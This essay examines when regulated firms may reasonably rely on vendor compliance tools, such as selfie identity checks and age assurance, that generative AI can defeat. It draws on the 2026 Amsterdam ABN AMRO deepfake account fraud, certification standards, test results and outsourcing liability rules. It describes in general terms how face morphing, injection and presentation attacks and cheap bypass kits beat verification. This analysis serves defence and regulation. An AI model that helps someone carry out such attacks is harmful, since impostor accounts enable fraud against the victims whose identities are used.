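# Reasonable reliance on AI compliance tools that generative AI can defeat

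## The checks the law requires and how generative AI gets past them

The law requires many businesses to run checks on the people they deal with. A bank must know who its customers are and watch for signs that their money comes from crime. A website that carries material unsuitable for children may have to establish how old its visitors are. Each such check is a mandated control, and a business that has to run one is a regulated firm. Firms now use compliance tools for much of this work. These tools are software that reads documents, compares faces or screens payments, usually supplied by an outside vendor and usually built on machine learning.

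Generative AI, which can produce realistic images, video and text, has given attackers new ways to fool compliance tools. When a tool fails, somebody has to decide whether the firm's reliance on it was reasonable. Reasonable reliance means trusting a tool or another party to a degree that the law accepts as careful, given what the firm knew or should have known. A Dutch bank fraud that came to trial in 2026 shows how the problem arises.

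### The ABN AMRO case

ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands, has let people open an account on their phones since 2015. Applicants originally sent a photo of a passport or identity card, a selfie, and a payment of one euro cent, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, a report of a court hearing in March 2026, mentions only the document and the selfie. Face recognition software compared the selfie with the photo on the document.

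In 2025 a 34-year-old man from Amsterdam beat this check dozens of times. Some of the identity documents he used came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat on Marktplaats, a classified-ads site, where the supposed landlord asked for a copy of their papers. For each application the man supplied an image of his own face, doctored to resemble the portrait on the document, and the bank opened an account in the victim's name.

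ABN AMRO caught him after one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie that showed a man's face. The bank looked into it and found the rest. Brightside, a company that trains staff to resist fraud, credits a human reviewer in its article *Deepfake Bank Fraud* with catching what the software had missed. That may be right, but DutchNews.nl does not report who noticed the mismatch. This matters a little because, if the software sent the application to a person over a weak match, it was doing part of its job.

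Border police later stopped the man at a checkpoint. According to iProov (2026), a company that sells software for detecting fake faces, officers found envelopes with debit cards and PINs for several ABN AMRO accounts, dozens of fake identity documents, and a chat log in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get round the bank's security. Security cameras had filmed him paying large sums of cash into the accounts. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, forging documents and using stolen personal details. He denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images.

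Reports differ on when the case ended because the court was due to rule on 31 March 2026 but instead ordered further investigation, as iProov reported in April. The man stayed in custody, and the Amsterdam district court convicted him on 17 June. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which carries the report of the Dutch broadcaster NOS, gives the sentence as thirty months in prison, six of them suspended, as prosecutors had requested in March. NOS counted 47 accounts, one more than the 46 cited at the March hearing.

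The court also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000 in compensation, about twice the €6,240 that prosecutors had sought, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is less than €300 per account, and ABN AMRO was probably not the party that suffered most. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things. In that fraud, a caller posing as bank staff persuades someone to move their money, so the losses fell first on the people who were deceived. The people whose papers he had used were left with bank accounts in their names that they had never asked for.

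### Who was at fault?

The conviction establishes the attacker's guilt, but not whether ABN AMRO should have stopped him. The conduct of others besides the bank might also matter.

ABN AMRO, a regulated firm, accepts on its web page *Know Your Client screening* that the law requires it to check its clients' identity and transactions. A regulated firm's compliance tool is often built by a vendor, which usually knows more than the firm does about how the tool fails. A regulator enforces the standard and can say what it expects of remote checks. For Dutch banks, the regulator is De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the country's central bank. Any of these parties could have made the attacker's work harder. A bank could pay for a better tool or send more applications to human reviewers, a vendor could warn its customers about a new kind of attack, and a regulator could set a higher minimum for everyone.

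Blame also depends on whether the firm had a duty of result or a duty of care. A firm breaches a duty of result whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however careful it was. In many countries, for example, a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if a faulty speedometer showed a lawful speed. A firm breaches a duty of care only when it did less than the standard required, whatever the outcome. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a parked van, the driver will usually escape blame if a competent garage had serviced the brakes on schedule and nothing had felt wrong since, but not if the driver had ignored a soft pedal for a week.

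Reasonable reliance matters mainly where the duty is one of care. A speeding driver is liable even if he trusted his speedometer, but a driver accused of neglecting his car can have a complete defence if he trusted a garage to maintain it. If ABN AMRO had been under a duty of result to keep impostors out, it would have breached that duty 46 or 47 times, leaving little to discuss except perhaps the size of the penalty. Under a duty of care, the answer depends on which tests the bank ran, what its vendor (if it had one) had told it, how many applications its staff looked at, and what it had heard about similar frauds elsewhere. Very little of that is public.

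DNB's description of the Dutch rules suggests that they require care. DNB calls banks gatekeepers that must know who their customers are, where their money comes from and what they mean to do with the account. The approach is risk-based, so riskier customers call for more extensive checks. Such a rule sets how much effort a bank must make, so an impostor getting through is not always a breach. Whether ABN AMRO made enough effort here is a separate question. DNB fined the bank €8.5 million in July 2026, soon after the verdict, but that does not settle the question because the fine was for its monitoring of high-risk customers in 2023 and 2024, before the man opened his accounts.

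### Three mandated controls

Identity verification, the control that failed in Amsterdam, confirms that an applicant is the person named in the evidence offered. In finance, it is part of "know your customer" checks. Remote checks are directly vulnerable to generative AI because they rely only on images and data that the applicant supplies.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) screening compares customers with sanctions lists and watches transactions for signs of crime. DNB expects banks to keep monitoring customers after accepting them and to report unusual transactions to FIU-NL, the Dutch financial intelligence unit, which passes suspicious ones to investigators. A fake face undermines this screening indirectly, by giving it the wrong identity to check. When an impostor opens an account in the name of a law-abiding tenant, the tool compares the tenant's name with the sanctions list and correctly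 finds nothing, while the person who controls the money goes unexamined. Transaction monitoring gives the bank a second chance to catch the impostor without judging faces, because large cash deposits look the same whoever's passport was used to open the account. In the prosecutors' account of the ABN AMRO fraud, the mismatched selfie exposed the scheme, and the cash deposits appear only as evidence against the man afterwards.

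Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age, whether by verification from evidence such as a passport, estimation from a face, or inference from behaviour. A tool that verifies age from a document and a selfie resembles a bank's identity check and has the same weak points. Software that estimates age from a face has no portrait to compare it with, so a false face only has to look old enough, not match a particular person. The likely attackers are teenagers who want to use a website. They have less money and skill than a fraud ring, but there are many of them, and one who succeeds can tell friends how.

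### How a remote identity check works

*The ABN AMRO Bank Case* (Patishman, 2026) describes remote onboarding, or signing up a customer at a distance, as a chain of checks that ends in a decision. Patishman is an executive at Regula, an identity verification vendor. The chain he describes is close to standard across the industry.

Attackers can break into the chain in two ways. A presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a photo, a mask or a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the software. Some vendors, including iProov, count replaying a recorded verification session as a separate class, but a recording still has to be presented to the camera or injected. Either attack may use a face that software has generated or altered, or a generated document, meaning an identity document that software has made up or changed.

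| Step | What the tool tests | Where the attack strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Whether it has a usable image of an identity document | Presentation attack with a copy or a screen; injection attack with a prepared image |
| Document authenticity | Whether the document looks like one that a government issued | Generated document |
| Face match | Whether the selfie and the document portrait show the same person | Generated or altered face, by either route |
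| Liveness detection | Whether a real, present person is in front of the camera | Presentation attack and injection attack |
| Decision | Whether the results together justify opening the account | No separate attack; errors from earlier steps carry through |

The documents in the ABN AMRO fraud carried real people's details, so a tool that looked for invented names or impossible document numbers would have found nothing wrong. The man seems to have had only copies, since the prospective tenants had sent copies to the fake landlord. If so, the bank's tool accepted either an image of a copy or a forged card based on one.

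The face match came next. Software of this kind turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how close the two sets are, and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The threshold has to leave some room, because people age, grow beards and take bad selfies, but more room means more false matches. An attacker can use that room by altering a face. Patishman calls the technique face morphing, in which the attacker adjusts one real face to resemble another without fully replacing it. iProov says that in the application that exposed the scheme, the deepfake had put the woman's eyes and mouth onto the man's face. A person could see what was wrong with the result. If Brightside is right that the software accepted it, the software had measured only how similar the features were.

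Brightside explains the limitation of face matching by separating consistency from presence. A face match tests whether two pictures agree, while liveness detection has to establish that a real person is there at the moment of capture, for instance by setting a challenge that nobody could have prepared for or by looking for traces of a screen or a mask. To counter injection attacks, the tool also has to judge where the images came from. According to Patishman, evidence about the device and data recorded at capture can help. NIST, the United States' federal standards body, treated injection attacks as a distinct problem when it revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025. According to iProov, the revision made detecting them a mandatory objective at the higher levels of assurance.

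iProov concludes that ABN AMRO lacked good liveness detection, and Brightside also says the bank's check did little to establish that a live person was present. Neither company shows that it knew what the bank was running. Patishman writes that ABN AMRO has not disclosed its set-up and offers his own explanation only as a likely reconstruction, while iProov concedes that public reports do not establish how the man delivered the altered selfies. iProov also sells the kind of product it says the bank lacked. How the man delivered the selfies bears directly on fault. If the bank's app accepted any uploaded photograph, a critic could fairly call the check weak even by the standards of 2025. If the man got past a working liveness test by injection, he beat a stronger defence, and the bank has a better case.

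The last step has a weakness that does not depend on this unknown. Patishman points out that the document may be genuine, a live person may have taken the selfie, and the face may be close enough to the portrait, yet the applicant may still not be the rightful holder. He adds that a single application may look believable where dozens do not, because the same face, device or pattern of submission recurs under different names. One man's features appeared throughout the series of selfies. Brightside says that the bank posted a debit card for each new account, and cards for several of them ended up in his car. A careful firm might well accept the first of these applications, but accepting the fortieth is much harder to excuse, because the firm already had the other thirty-nine as evidence against it.

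### What an attack costs

The Amsterdam fraud suggests that producing a convincing false applicant takes little skill or effort. The man got the documents through an advert and some browsing, and the court heard nothing to suggest rare technical skill. This matters because a bank could hardly be blamed for letting in a false applicant that only a state intelligence service could produce.

*$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026), from the trade newspaper American Banker, reports a talk by Eric Huber, head of adversarial intelligence at TD Bank, at a large security conference in March 2026. According to the article, a criminal can buy stolen personal data, the means to print a counterfeit document and an AI face generator for less than $300. Together these are enough to open an account under a real name with a false face in less than five minutes. A stolen Social Security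 number costs as little as $20 and a full background report $100. Sellers advertise openly on the messaging app Telegram, run courses for beginners, and update their software when defences change.

The article goes somewhat further than its evidence when it says that such a kit defeats whatever liveness checks a bank relies on. Huber showed a video of one program beating the liveness check of one exchange. The video is good evidence that some tools in real use fail against a cheap attack, but weaker evidence of how the strongest tools would fare. Huber is a more useful witness than most because he works for a bank and was warning his own industry about a shared weakness. He also told the audience that criminals had been defeating biometric checks with older, established software, so the problem did not begin with the latest video generators.

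American Banker also cites an alert from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. FinCEN warned financial institutions that generative AI had greatly reduced the resources needed to make convincing false content, and that criminals were playing prepared deepfake videos during live verification checks. According to Brightside, MIT Technology Review found sellers of bypass tools in roughly two dozen Telegram channels, some of them naming well-known banks and exchanges as targets.

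In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who, according to iProov, had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts. They had merged their own faces with the portraits on the cards, much as the man in Amsterdam did, and about 30 of the applications succeeded. That success rate comes from a single ring that police caught, so it doesn't show how banks in general perform, but the case does show that the ABN AMRO fraud was not isolated.

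Vendors publish far larger numbers. iProov reports that injection attacks on Apple's iOS phones rose by 1,151% year over year in the second half of 2025, and Brightside cites a claim that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts. Brightside, which sells training, advises readers to treat such figures only as a sign of direction, because most come from companies that sell deepfake detection and their methods are not comparable. iProov also doesn't give the starting count for the iOS figure, so a bank can't tell whether attacks rose from a handful or from thousands.

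## What a test result tells a firm about its tool

A firm that doubts its vendor's figures can ask for an independent test result, and the vendor will usually produce a certificate or a confirmation letter from a laboratory. How far the firm can rely on that document depends on what the laboratory did and how much has changed since.

### Inside a certificate

iBeta, a testing laboratory in Colorado, issued a typical letter in August 2024 for Payface, a vendor of face recognition software. iBeta's *Payface PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) covers two versions of one app, the first on a Samsung phone and the second on an iPhone. PAD stands for presentation attack detection, the standards' term for liveness detection. Testers made one genuine attempt for every three fake ones until they had tried each of five kinds of fake 150 times on each phone. None of the 1,500 attacks got through.

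Two rates summarise a test of this sort. The attack acceptance rate is the share of attacks using one kind of fake that the tool mistakes for a real person. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine people whom the tool mistakes for attackers. *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the international standard behind iBeta's tests and usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, calls these rates APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) and BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate).

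Neither the attack acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone, because a tool that rejected everybody would have a perfect attack acceptance rate of 0%. iBeta's letter for Payface gives that rate but refers readers to a separate final report for the false rejection rate. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* says that ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so iBeta chose its own limits of 0% for attack acceptance and often 15% for false rejection. Paravision sells liveness software and prefers a rival test in which it did well, but iBeta's public list of letters does have a column for the false rejection limit. A vendor could therefore hold a letter reporting 0% attack acceptance for a tool that rejects one genuine applicant in seven.

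A tool with a clean score may also have a small failure rate. A tool that let through 2% of attacks of one kind would still stop all 150 attempts about one time in twenty, since 0.98^150 is about 0.05. Statisticians usually take 0 misses in 150 attempts to mean that the true rate is probably below 2%. Even that assumes the attempts are independent, and 150 attempts with the same few masks are not.

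Under the standard, testers score each kind of fake separately because an average can hide a weakness against one kind. ISO/IEC gives the example of two tools facing ten kinds of fake. Tool A always stops nine kinds and never stops the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Tool B catches 85% of each kind. Tool A has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time.

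The level on a certificate indicates how much effort went into the fakes. iBeta's Level 2 test uses five kinds of fake that cost up to $300 each, such as silicone or latex masks, according to Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2*. The criminal kit that American Banker described has the same price, but an AI face generator is a different kind of attack from a latex mask. Level 3 adds custom-made, highly realistic masks and gives testers more time to study the system, as iBeta staff explained in Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a post that iBeta sponsored. According to the same post, vendors may retry twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing the test itself. A buyer who sees only the pass letter can't tell whether the product passed at the first attempt.

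### Attacks outside the test

The largest gap in a presentation attack certificate is that a tool can pass at any level without being tested against injection attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the camera and leaves everything else, including the security of the system as a whole, outside its scope. In the Amsterdam fraud, such a certificate would have covered only one of the two routes the man may have used.

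Face morphing, which Patishman suspects in that fraud, has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 20059, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*. The standard sets out how to measure resistance to morphed faces when a person first enrols. A liveness certificate also does not cover the error in software that estimates age from a face.

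ISO/IEC explains in the standard's introduction that a laboratory testing face matching can recruit a representative sample of people and expect similar error rates from a different sample. Nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes, because attackers keep inventing new ones. ISO/IEC therefore warns that error rates for one set of fakes don't carry over to another set, and that a different laboratory may not reproduce them. If a tool has an error rate of 0% against five kinds of mask, the firm still doesn't know its error rate against a sixth kind.

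The European standards body CEN published a specification for the injection route, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), in November 2024. It separates the method, or the way false data gets in, from the instrument, or the false image or video itself. A tool may block the method, recognise the instrument, or do both. Testers rate each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires. Because CEN leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard, a firm that wants evidence on both routes needs two tests.

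iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification in 2026. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another post that iBeta sponsored, its standards specialist David Yambay explains that an attack's rating can fall as technology makes it easier. Each test level covers attacks up to a certain rating, so more attacks come within a level as they get easier. Two certificates for the same level, issued a few years apart, may therefore cover quite different attacks.

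Yambay calls the European document a stopgap until ISO/IEC publishes its own injection standard, ISO/IEC 25456, planned for 2027. That standard starts from the CEN text. Some European firms can't wait for it because ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing services, already requires injection testing with documented evidence, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

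The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its work on replacing passwords, certifies the selfie check as a whole. According to its *Face Verification*, its laboratories test for deepfakes and injection attacks as well as liveness, matching and bias. In *FIDO Certified Products*, iProov's public entry shows 0.00% of impostor attacks accepted and 0.14% of genuine users rejected, while the Finnish vendor Candour's shows 1.76% and 4.40%. A buyer can compare the two products on security and convenience, which iBeta pass letters would not allow.

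### What NIST adds

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), whose volume on identity proofing is SP 800-63A-4, sets requirements for the service that runs the check as well as for the software. NIST writes for US federal agencies, but private firms can follow the guidelines too. A service that collects faces remotely must keep its impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%, measured by the ISO/IEC method. IAPAR is the share of attacks with one kind of fake that the whole system accepts, after both matching and liveness detection. A compliant service could therefore accept nearly 70 of every 1,000 such attacks.

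NIST also requires independent laboratories to test the algorithms periodically, and requires services to assess them in conditions close to real use, on devices their users are likely to have. Services must publish at least a summary of the performance results.

NIST's requirements on injection go further than iProov's summary suggested. They apply to every remote process that captures documents or faces or uses a video session, not only at the higher levels of assurance. The service must have technical controls that make it more likely images come from a genuine camera, and must analyse everything submitted for signs of forgery. It must also test its image analysis against available forged media, record which kinds it tried and how often the software missed them, and give the results to firms that rely on it if they ask. NIST admits that liveness detection and live document capture do not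 stop every injection attack, and recommends human review to catch errors.

The right to ask for those figures is the most useful part of the document for a regulated firm. With a list of the forged media tested and the miss rate for each, a firm can see which recent attacks the test left out, which it can't learn from a "Level 2" pass letter.

### From the laboratory to the field

The best public comparison of liveness tools is the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, run by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS used the same thresholds to test six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the images. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the active systems and one of the passive systems met the threshold for stopping attacks.

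Paravision's passive system, the one that succeeded, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Paravision reports that its software scored 0% on both measures in iBeta's Level 2 test. The gap is small, and the two tests may have used different versions of the software, but even the best performer did slightly worse when a second laboratory chose the attacks.

The contrast is sharper for Incode, another vendor. iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) concerns the most demanding level that iBeta offers. Incode reports that its software had the second-lowest attack acceptance rate among the passive systems in the DHS test, but that software must have missed the DHS threshold, which only Paravision met. Again, the products may not have been identical, but a buyer who knew only about the Level 3 letter would have been surprised by the DHS result.

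In an earlier round of the DHS programme, DHS recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 attacks on 21 systems, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median error rate on printed photos and screens was 2%, but one system let through 88%. Requiring a laboratory letter on liveness would have steered a buyer away from that system, but the letter would not have covered the document check. In the 2025 round, five of seven document tools accepted too many forgeries to meet the DHS threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

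False rejections also rise when conditions worsen. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on photographs of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of phone. Eight of the systems were already in operational use. The vendors had set them to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as successful if it rejected fewer than 3% on the phone model where it did worst.

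With office lighting and a member of staff guiding the volunteer, seven of the nine systems succeeded. Four succeeded when volunteers used a selfie app alone, as a customer at home would, and only one succeeded in dim light. One system rejected no genuine users in office light on any phone, but rejected 66% of them in dim light on an iPhone 14. The researchers' statistical model predicts that a typical system with a false rejection rate of 1.4% in office light would reach 2.8% with the selfie app and 5.4% in dim light. The researchers ran no attacks, so the study does not show whether security also slips. It might, because a firm whose genuine customers keep failing will be tempted to loosen the setting.

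The gap between academic and field results seems wider for software that checks the image itself for signs of a deepfake. Researchers usually score these detectors by AUC, where 1.0 means perfect separation of real from fake and 0.5 means guessing. The standard field test is now Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that, on this test, open-source detectors lost about half of the AUC they had scored on academic datasets, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Losing half its AUC would put a near-perfect detector close to guessing.

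*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that three open-source models scored between 61% and 69% accuracy even after retraining, while the best commercial detector scored 82%. The researchers then tuned one of the simple open-source approaches more carefully and reached 81%. So part of the gap came from poor tuning, which a diligent vendor can fix.

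In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) built their own test of more than 500,000 deepfake images made with current generators. Fewer than half of the detectors they tried scored above 0.60 AUC, and the worst scored 0.50. Ordinary image compression lowered the scores significantly. The code is in a repository owned by Sumsub, an identity verification vendor with an interest in showing that free detectors are weak, but the result agrees with what other researchers found on social media images.

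The field scores in these detector studies are a poor estimate of how often a bank's selfie check will fail. A detector that examines an image from social media can analyze only that image, but a compliance tool controls the capture session, so it can also examine the phone and the camera feed, or ask the user to move. The scores are still a reason for concern about the part of the tool that judges whether a face looks generated.

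Asking the user to move does not fully solve the problem. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports a small experiment with 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with software that swapped faces in real time. Random gesture requests improved detection overall compared with a session without gestures, but the benefit varied by gesture and attack and was sometimes small or absent. The study is a proof of concept, too small to rank commercial products. The researchers note that the gestures in commercial tools are often chosen by intuition.

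### A worked example

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are attacks. Suppose its tool is certified as accepting 2% of known attacks, and it rejects 3% of genuine applicants. At those rates, the tool admits 20 attackers and turns away 2,970 of the 99,000 genuine applicants.

Now suppose half of the attackers switch to a new method that succeeds 40% of the time. Of the 500 who stay with the old methods, 10 get through, and of the 500 who switch, 200 get through. The bank now admits 210 attackers under the same certificate, more than ten times as many as before.

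| | All use known methods | Half switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 20 | 210 | 400 |
| Attackers stopped | 980 | 790 | 600 |
| Genuine applicants rejected | 2,970 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Total rejections | 3,950 | 3,760 | 3,570 |
| Attack acceptance rate on the certificate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The row for total rejections shows why a bank may not notice. The bank can count the applications it rejects, but it doesn't know which accepted ones were attacks until something else goes wrong. When half the attackers switch, rejections fall by 190, or about 5%. A manager who watches only that figure might even welcome the drop as a sign that fewer genuine customers are having trouble.

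Real rejection figures are even noisier. In *Innovations for Identity Proofing and Transaction Monitoring* (Ehrich, Harris and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American nonprofit FinRegLab, banks said in interviews that they rejected more than 30% of online applications for new accounts, and in some cases as many as 90%, because they could not verify the applicant's identity or feared it was invented. A firm would not notice a drop of 190 among 30,000 rejections.

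The bank could make the tool stricter. Suppose this halves the new method's success rate to 20% but raises false rejections from 3% to 5%. If half the attackers use the new method, the bank stops 100 more attackers and turns away 1,980 more genuine people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each false account causes and whether the bank can send doubtful cases to a human reviewer instead of refusing them.

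### How long a certificate stays good evidence

A laboratory's letter justifies believing that, on the day of the test, one version of a tool running on the named phones stopped particular kinds of fakes made on a particular budget. That is enough to show that the firm did not buy a hopeless tool. It does not justify believing that the tool will stop 98% or 100% of next year's attacks, because attackers can use methods the laboratory never tried. The letter supports no conclusion about injection attacks unless the test covered them.

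The published documents differ on how long a test result remains valid, and nothing in the research supports a single period. The Payface letter has no expiry date. The FIDO entries for iProov and Candour expire in January 2028, but the laboratories tested both products against requirements from April 2024, so the list of required attacks will be almost four years old by then. NIST asks for periodic testing but does not set an interval.

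A test result probably goes out of date faster for some attacks than for others. A printed photo or a latex mask will be much the same in three years, so a result against those should last as long as the software. Generated faces change with each new generator, so a result against them could be out of date within months. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic and US government detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found neither group good enough, though the government detectors did clearly worse. It attributes this partly to older training data, and suggests that the government detectors may have stopped receiving updates when the programme that funded them ended.

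A vendor's updates can shorten the time a firm can rely on a test result. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and iBeta stresses in Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers* that its confirmation applies only to the version tested. Candour's FIDO entry lists five components, each with a version number. A firm can compare those numbers with the versions it runs to see whether it is relying on a later version that the laboratory did not test.

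## Who answers when a vendor's check fails

Suppose a bank's certificate is recent, the version numbers match, and an impostor gets through anyway. The regulator will still look to the bank, even if the bank blames its vendor, because the law generally lets a regulated firm pay someone else to run a required control but not transfer the duty itself.

### What outsourcing leaves with the firm

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering law, Regulation 2024/1624, has the most detailed rules on this. Most of it applies from July 2027. Under Article 18, a bank may outsource many of its checks but stays fully liable for whatever the service provider does or fails to do. The bank must notify its supervisor before the provider starts, put the arrangement in writing, and check the provider's work regularly. It must also be able to show that it understands the provider's methods and why they suit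 the bank's own risks. This is hard if the vendor treats its detection methods as a trade secret. The requirement therefore gives banks a practical reason to ask for the kind of miss rates that NIST wants identity services to disclose.

A bank must make a few decisions itself, including whether to accept a customer and how risky to rate them. If its app opens an account whenever the vendor's software returns a pass, the bank comes close to outsourcing the decision to accept the customer. It could argue that it made that decision when it wrote the app's rule, but Article 18 doesn't settle whether that is enough.

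Other rules reach the same result more directly. Regulation 39 of the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 allows a firm to use an outsourced provider only if their agreement leaves the firm liable for any failure to apply the checks. An American bank may let a car dealer verify the identity of someone taking out a car loan, but the banking agencies hold the bank responsible for the dealer's work. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, holds a regulated service responsible for age checks whether it runs them itself or buys them from a vendor, and urges services to carry out regular due diligence on their vendors (*Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, 2026). According to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, sites that publish their own pornography must also keep a written record of how they or an outside provider use age checks.

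A careful driver who trusts a competent garage may escape blame even if the mechanic was careless. Under the outsourcing rule a bank can't, because the vendor's carelessness counts as the bank's own. If a vendor accidentally switches off its liveness detection for a week, the bank has gone without it for that week, however sensibly it chose the vendor. The bank still has a defence if it and the vendor both did the work properly and the attacker got through anyway, since a duty of care allows for that. So a bank that pleads reasonable reliance has to defend the vendor's conduct as well as its own, often with documents that only the vendor holds.

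### The American exception

American banks have one real way to shift responsibility for a failed check. Each bank must have a customer identification program, a written set of procedures for establishing who its customers are. Under 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), the program may specify when the bank will rely on another financial institution to carry out some of those procedures. When the US Treasury and the banking agencies adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank that meets the conditions for reliance is not responsible if the other institution does the job badly. The clause is therefore a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability for a failed check if it took stated steps.

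A bank may rely on another institution only under strict conditions. The customer must be opening an account with that institution or already have an account or similar formal relationship there. A federal rule must require the institution to run an anti-money-laundering program, and a "federal functional regulator" (a federal banking agency or one of the two agencies that regulate securities and derivatives markets) must oversee it. The institution must also sign a contract promising to certify every year that its program is in place and that it or its agent will carry out the bank's procedures. The bank's reliance must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

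A brokerage firm can meet all of these. Suppose a brokerage customer opens an account at a bank in the same group, and the bank relies on the brokerage's identity check. If the customer turns out to be an impostor who used a doctored selfie, the bank has not broken the identification rule, provided it had the contract and certificates and no reason to distrust the brokerage. The bank still has to screen the customer against sanctions lists and monitor the account, because the clause covers only the identification program.

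A software vendor fails nearly every condition. The applicant has no account with it and may never have heard of it. No federal rule requires it to run an anti-money-laundering program, and no federal functional regulator oversees it. A contract promising certificates can't fix these failures. A bank can't rely on some financial businesses under this clause either. A money transmitter, for example, must run an anti-money-laundering program, but its licences usually come from the states.

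The brokerage may itself use a vendor, since the clause allows an agent to do the work. If that vendor's tool lets the impostor in, the bank that relied on the brokerage can be safe while the brokerage has to answer for the software. The clause can move responsibility from one supervised institution to another, but a supervised institution is always responsible.

The rules elsewhere also allow one supervised firm to use another's check, but without the protection. Under Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, countries may let a firm rely on a third party to identify the customer and whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer, and to establish what the account is for. The firm must get the information immediately, make sure it can get copies of the documents on request, and satisfy itself that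 the third party is supervised for this work. The firm remains ultimately responsible. FATF's interpretive note adds that the recommendation doesn't apply to outsourcing, where a provider follows the firm's own procedures under the firm's control. Articles 48 and 49 of the EU regulation and UK regulation 39 follow the same pattern.

| Rule | Whose check a firm may rely on | Who answers if that check fails |
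|---|---|---|
| US, 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6) | A federally regulated financial institution with its own anti-money-laundering program and a relationship with the customer | Not the bank, if it met the conditions |
| FATF Recommendation 17 | A third party that is subject to customer checks and supervision | The firm that relied |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624, Articles 48 and 49 | Another firm under the EU rules, or under equivalent rules abroad | The firm that relied |
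| UK regulation 39 | Another firm under the UK regulations, or under equivalent rules abroad | The firm that relied |

Outside the United States, relying on another firm's check is convenient, but it gives a bank no defence if that firm was fooled. The customer needn't produce the same passport twice, and the second firm needn't control how the first one works. The American clause is more generous than the international standard on this point, but it seems unlikely to make banks careless, because every institution they can rely on has its own federal regulator.

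### Pornhub and Apple's age check

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. When Pornhub returned to the UK in 2026, its Montreal-based owner, Aylo, relied on a check that it neither runs nor buys.

Aylo complied at first by requiring British visitors to enter a credit card or upload identification, according to 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again*. Aylo then complained that its UK traffic had fallen by 77% while sites that ignored the law grew. BBC News reports the 77% figure in *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* but had not verified it. Ofcom replied that the ten most popular sites all had age checks and that growing traffic could itself trigger an investigation. On 2 February 2026 Aylo shut out UK visitors who had not already verified their age, saying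 it would no longer take part in a "failed system".

Aylo wanted age checks done on the user's device, and in November 2025 it had written to Apple, Google and Microsoft to ask for this. Biometric Update's *Aylo says OSA makes business impossible* reports that Solomon Friedman, a partner at Aylo's owner, Ethical Capital Partners, argued that parental controls on a phone or computer work whether or not a site obeys the law. This is a serious point, because an age check on Pornhub does nothing about sites that don't check ages.

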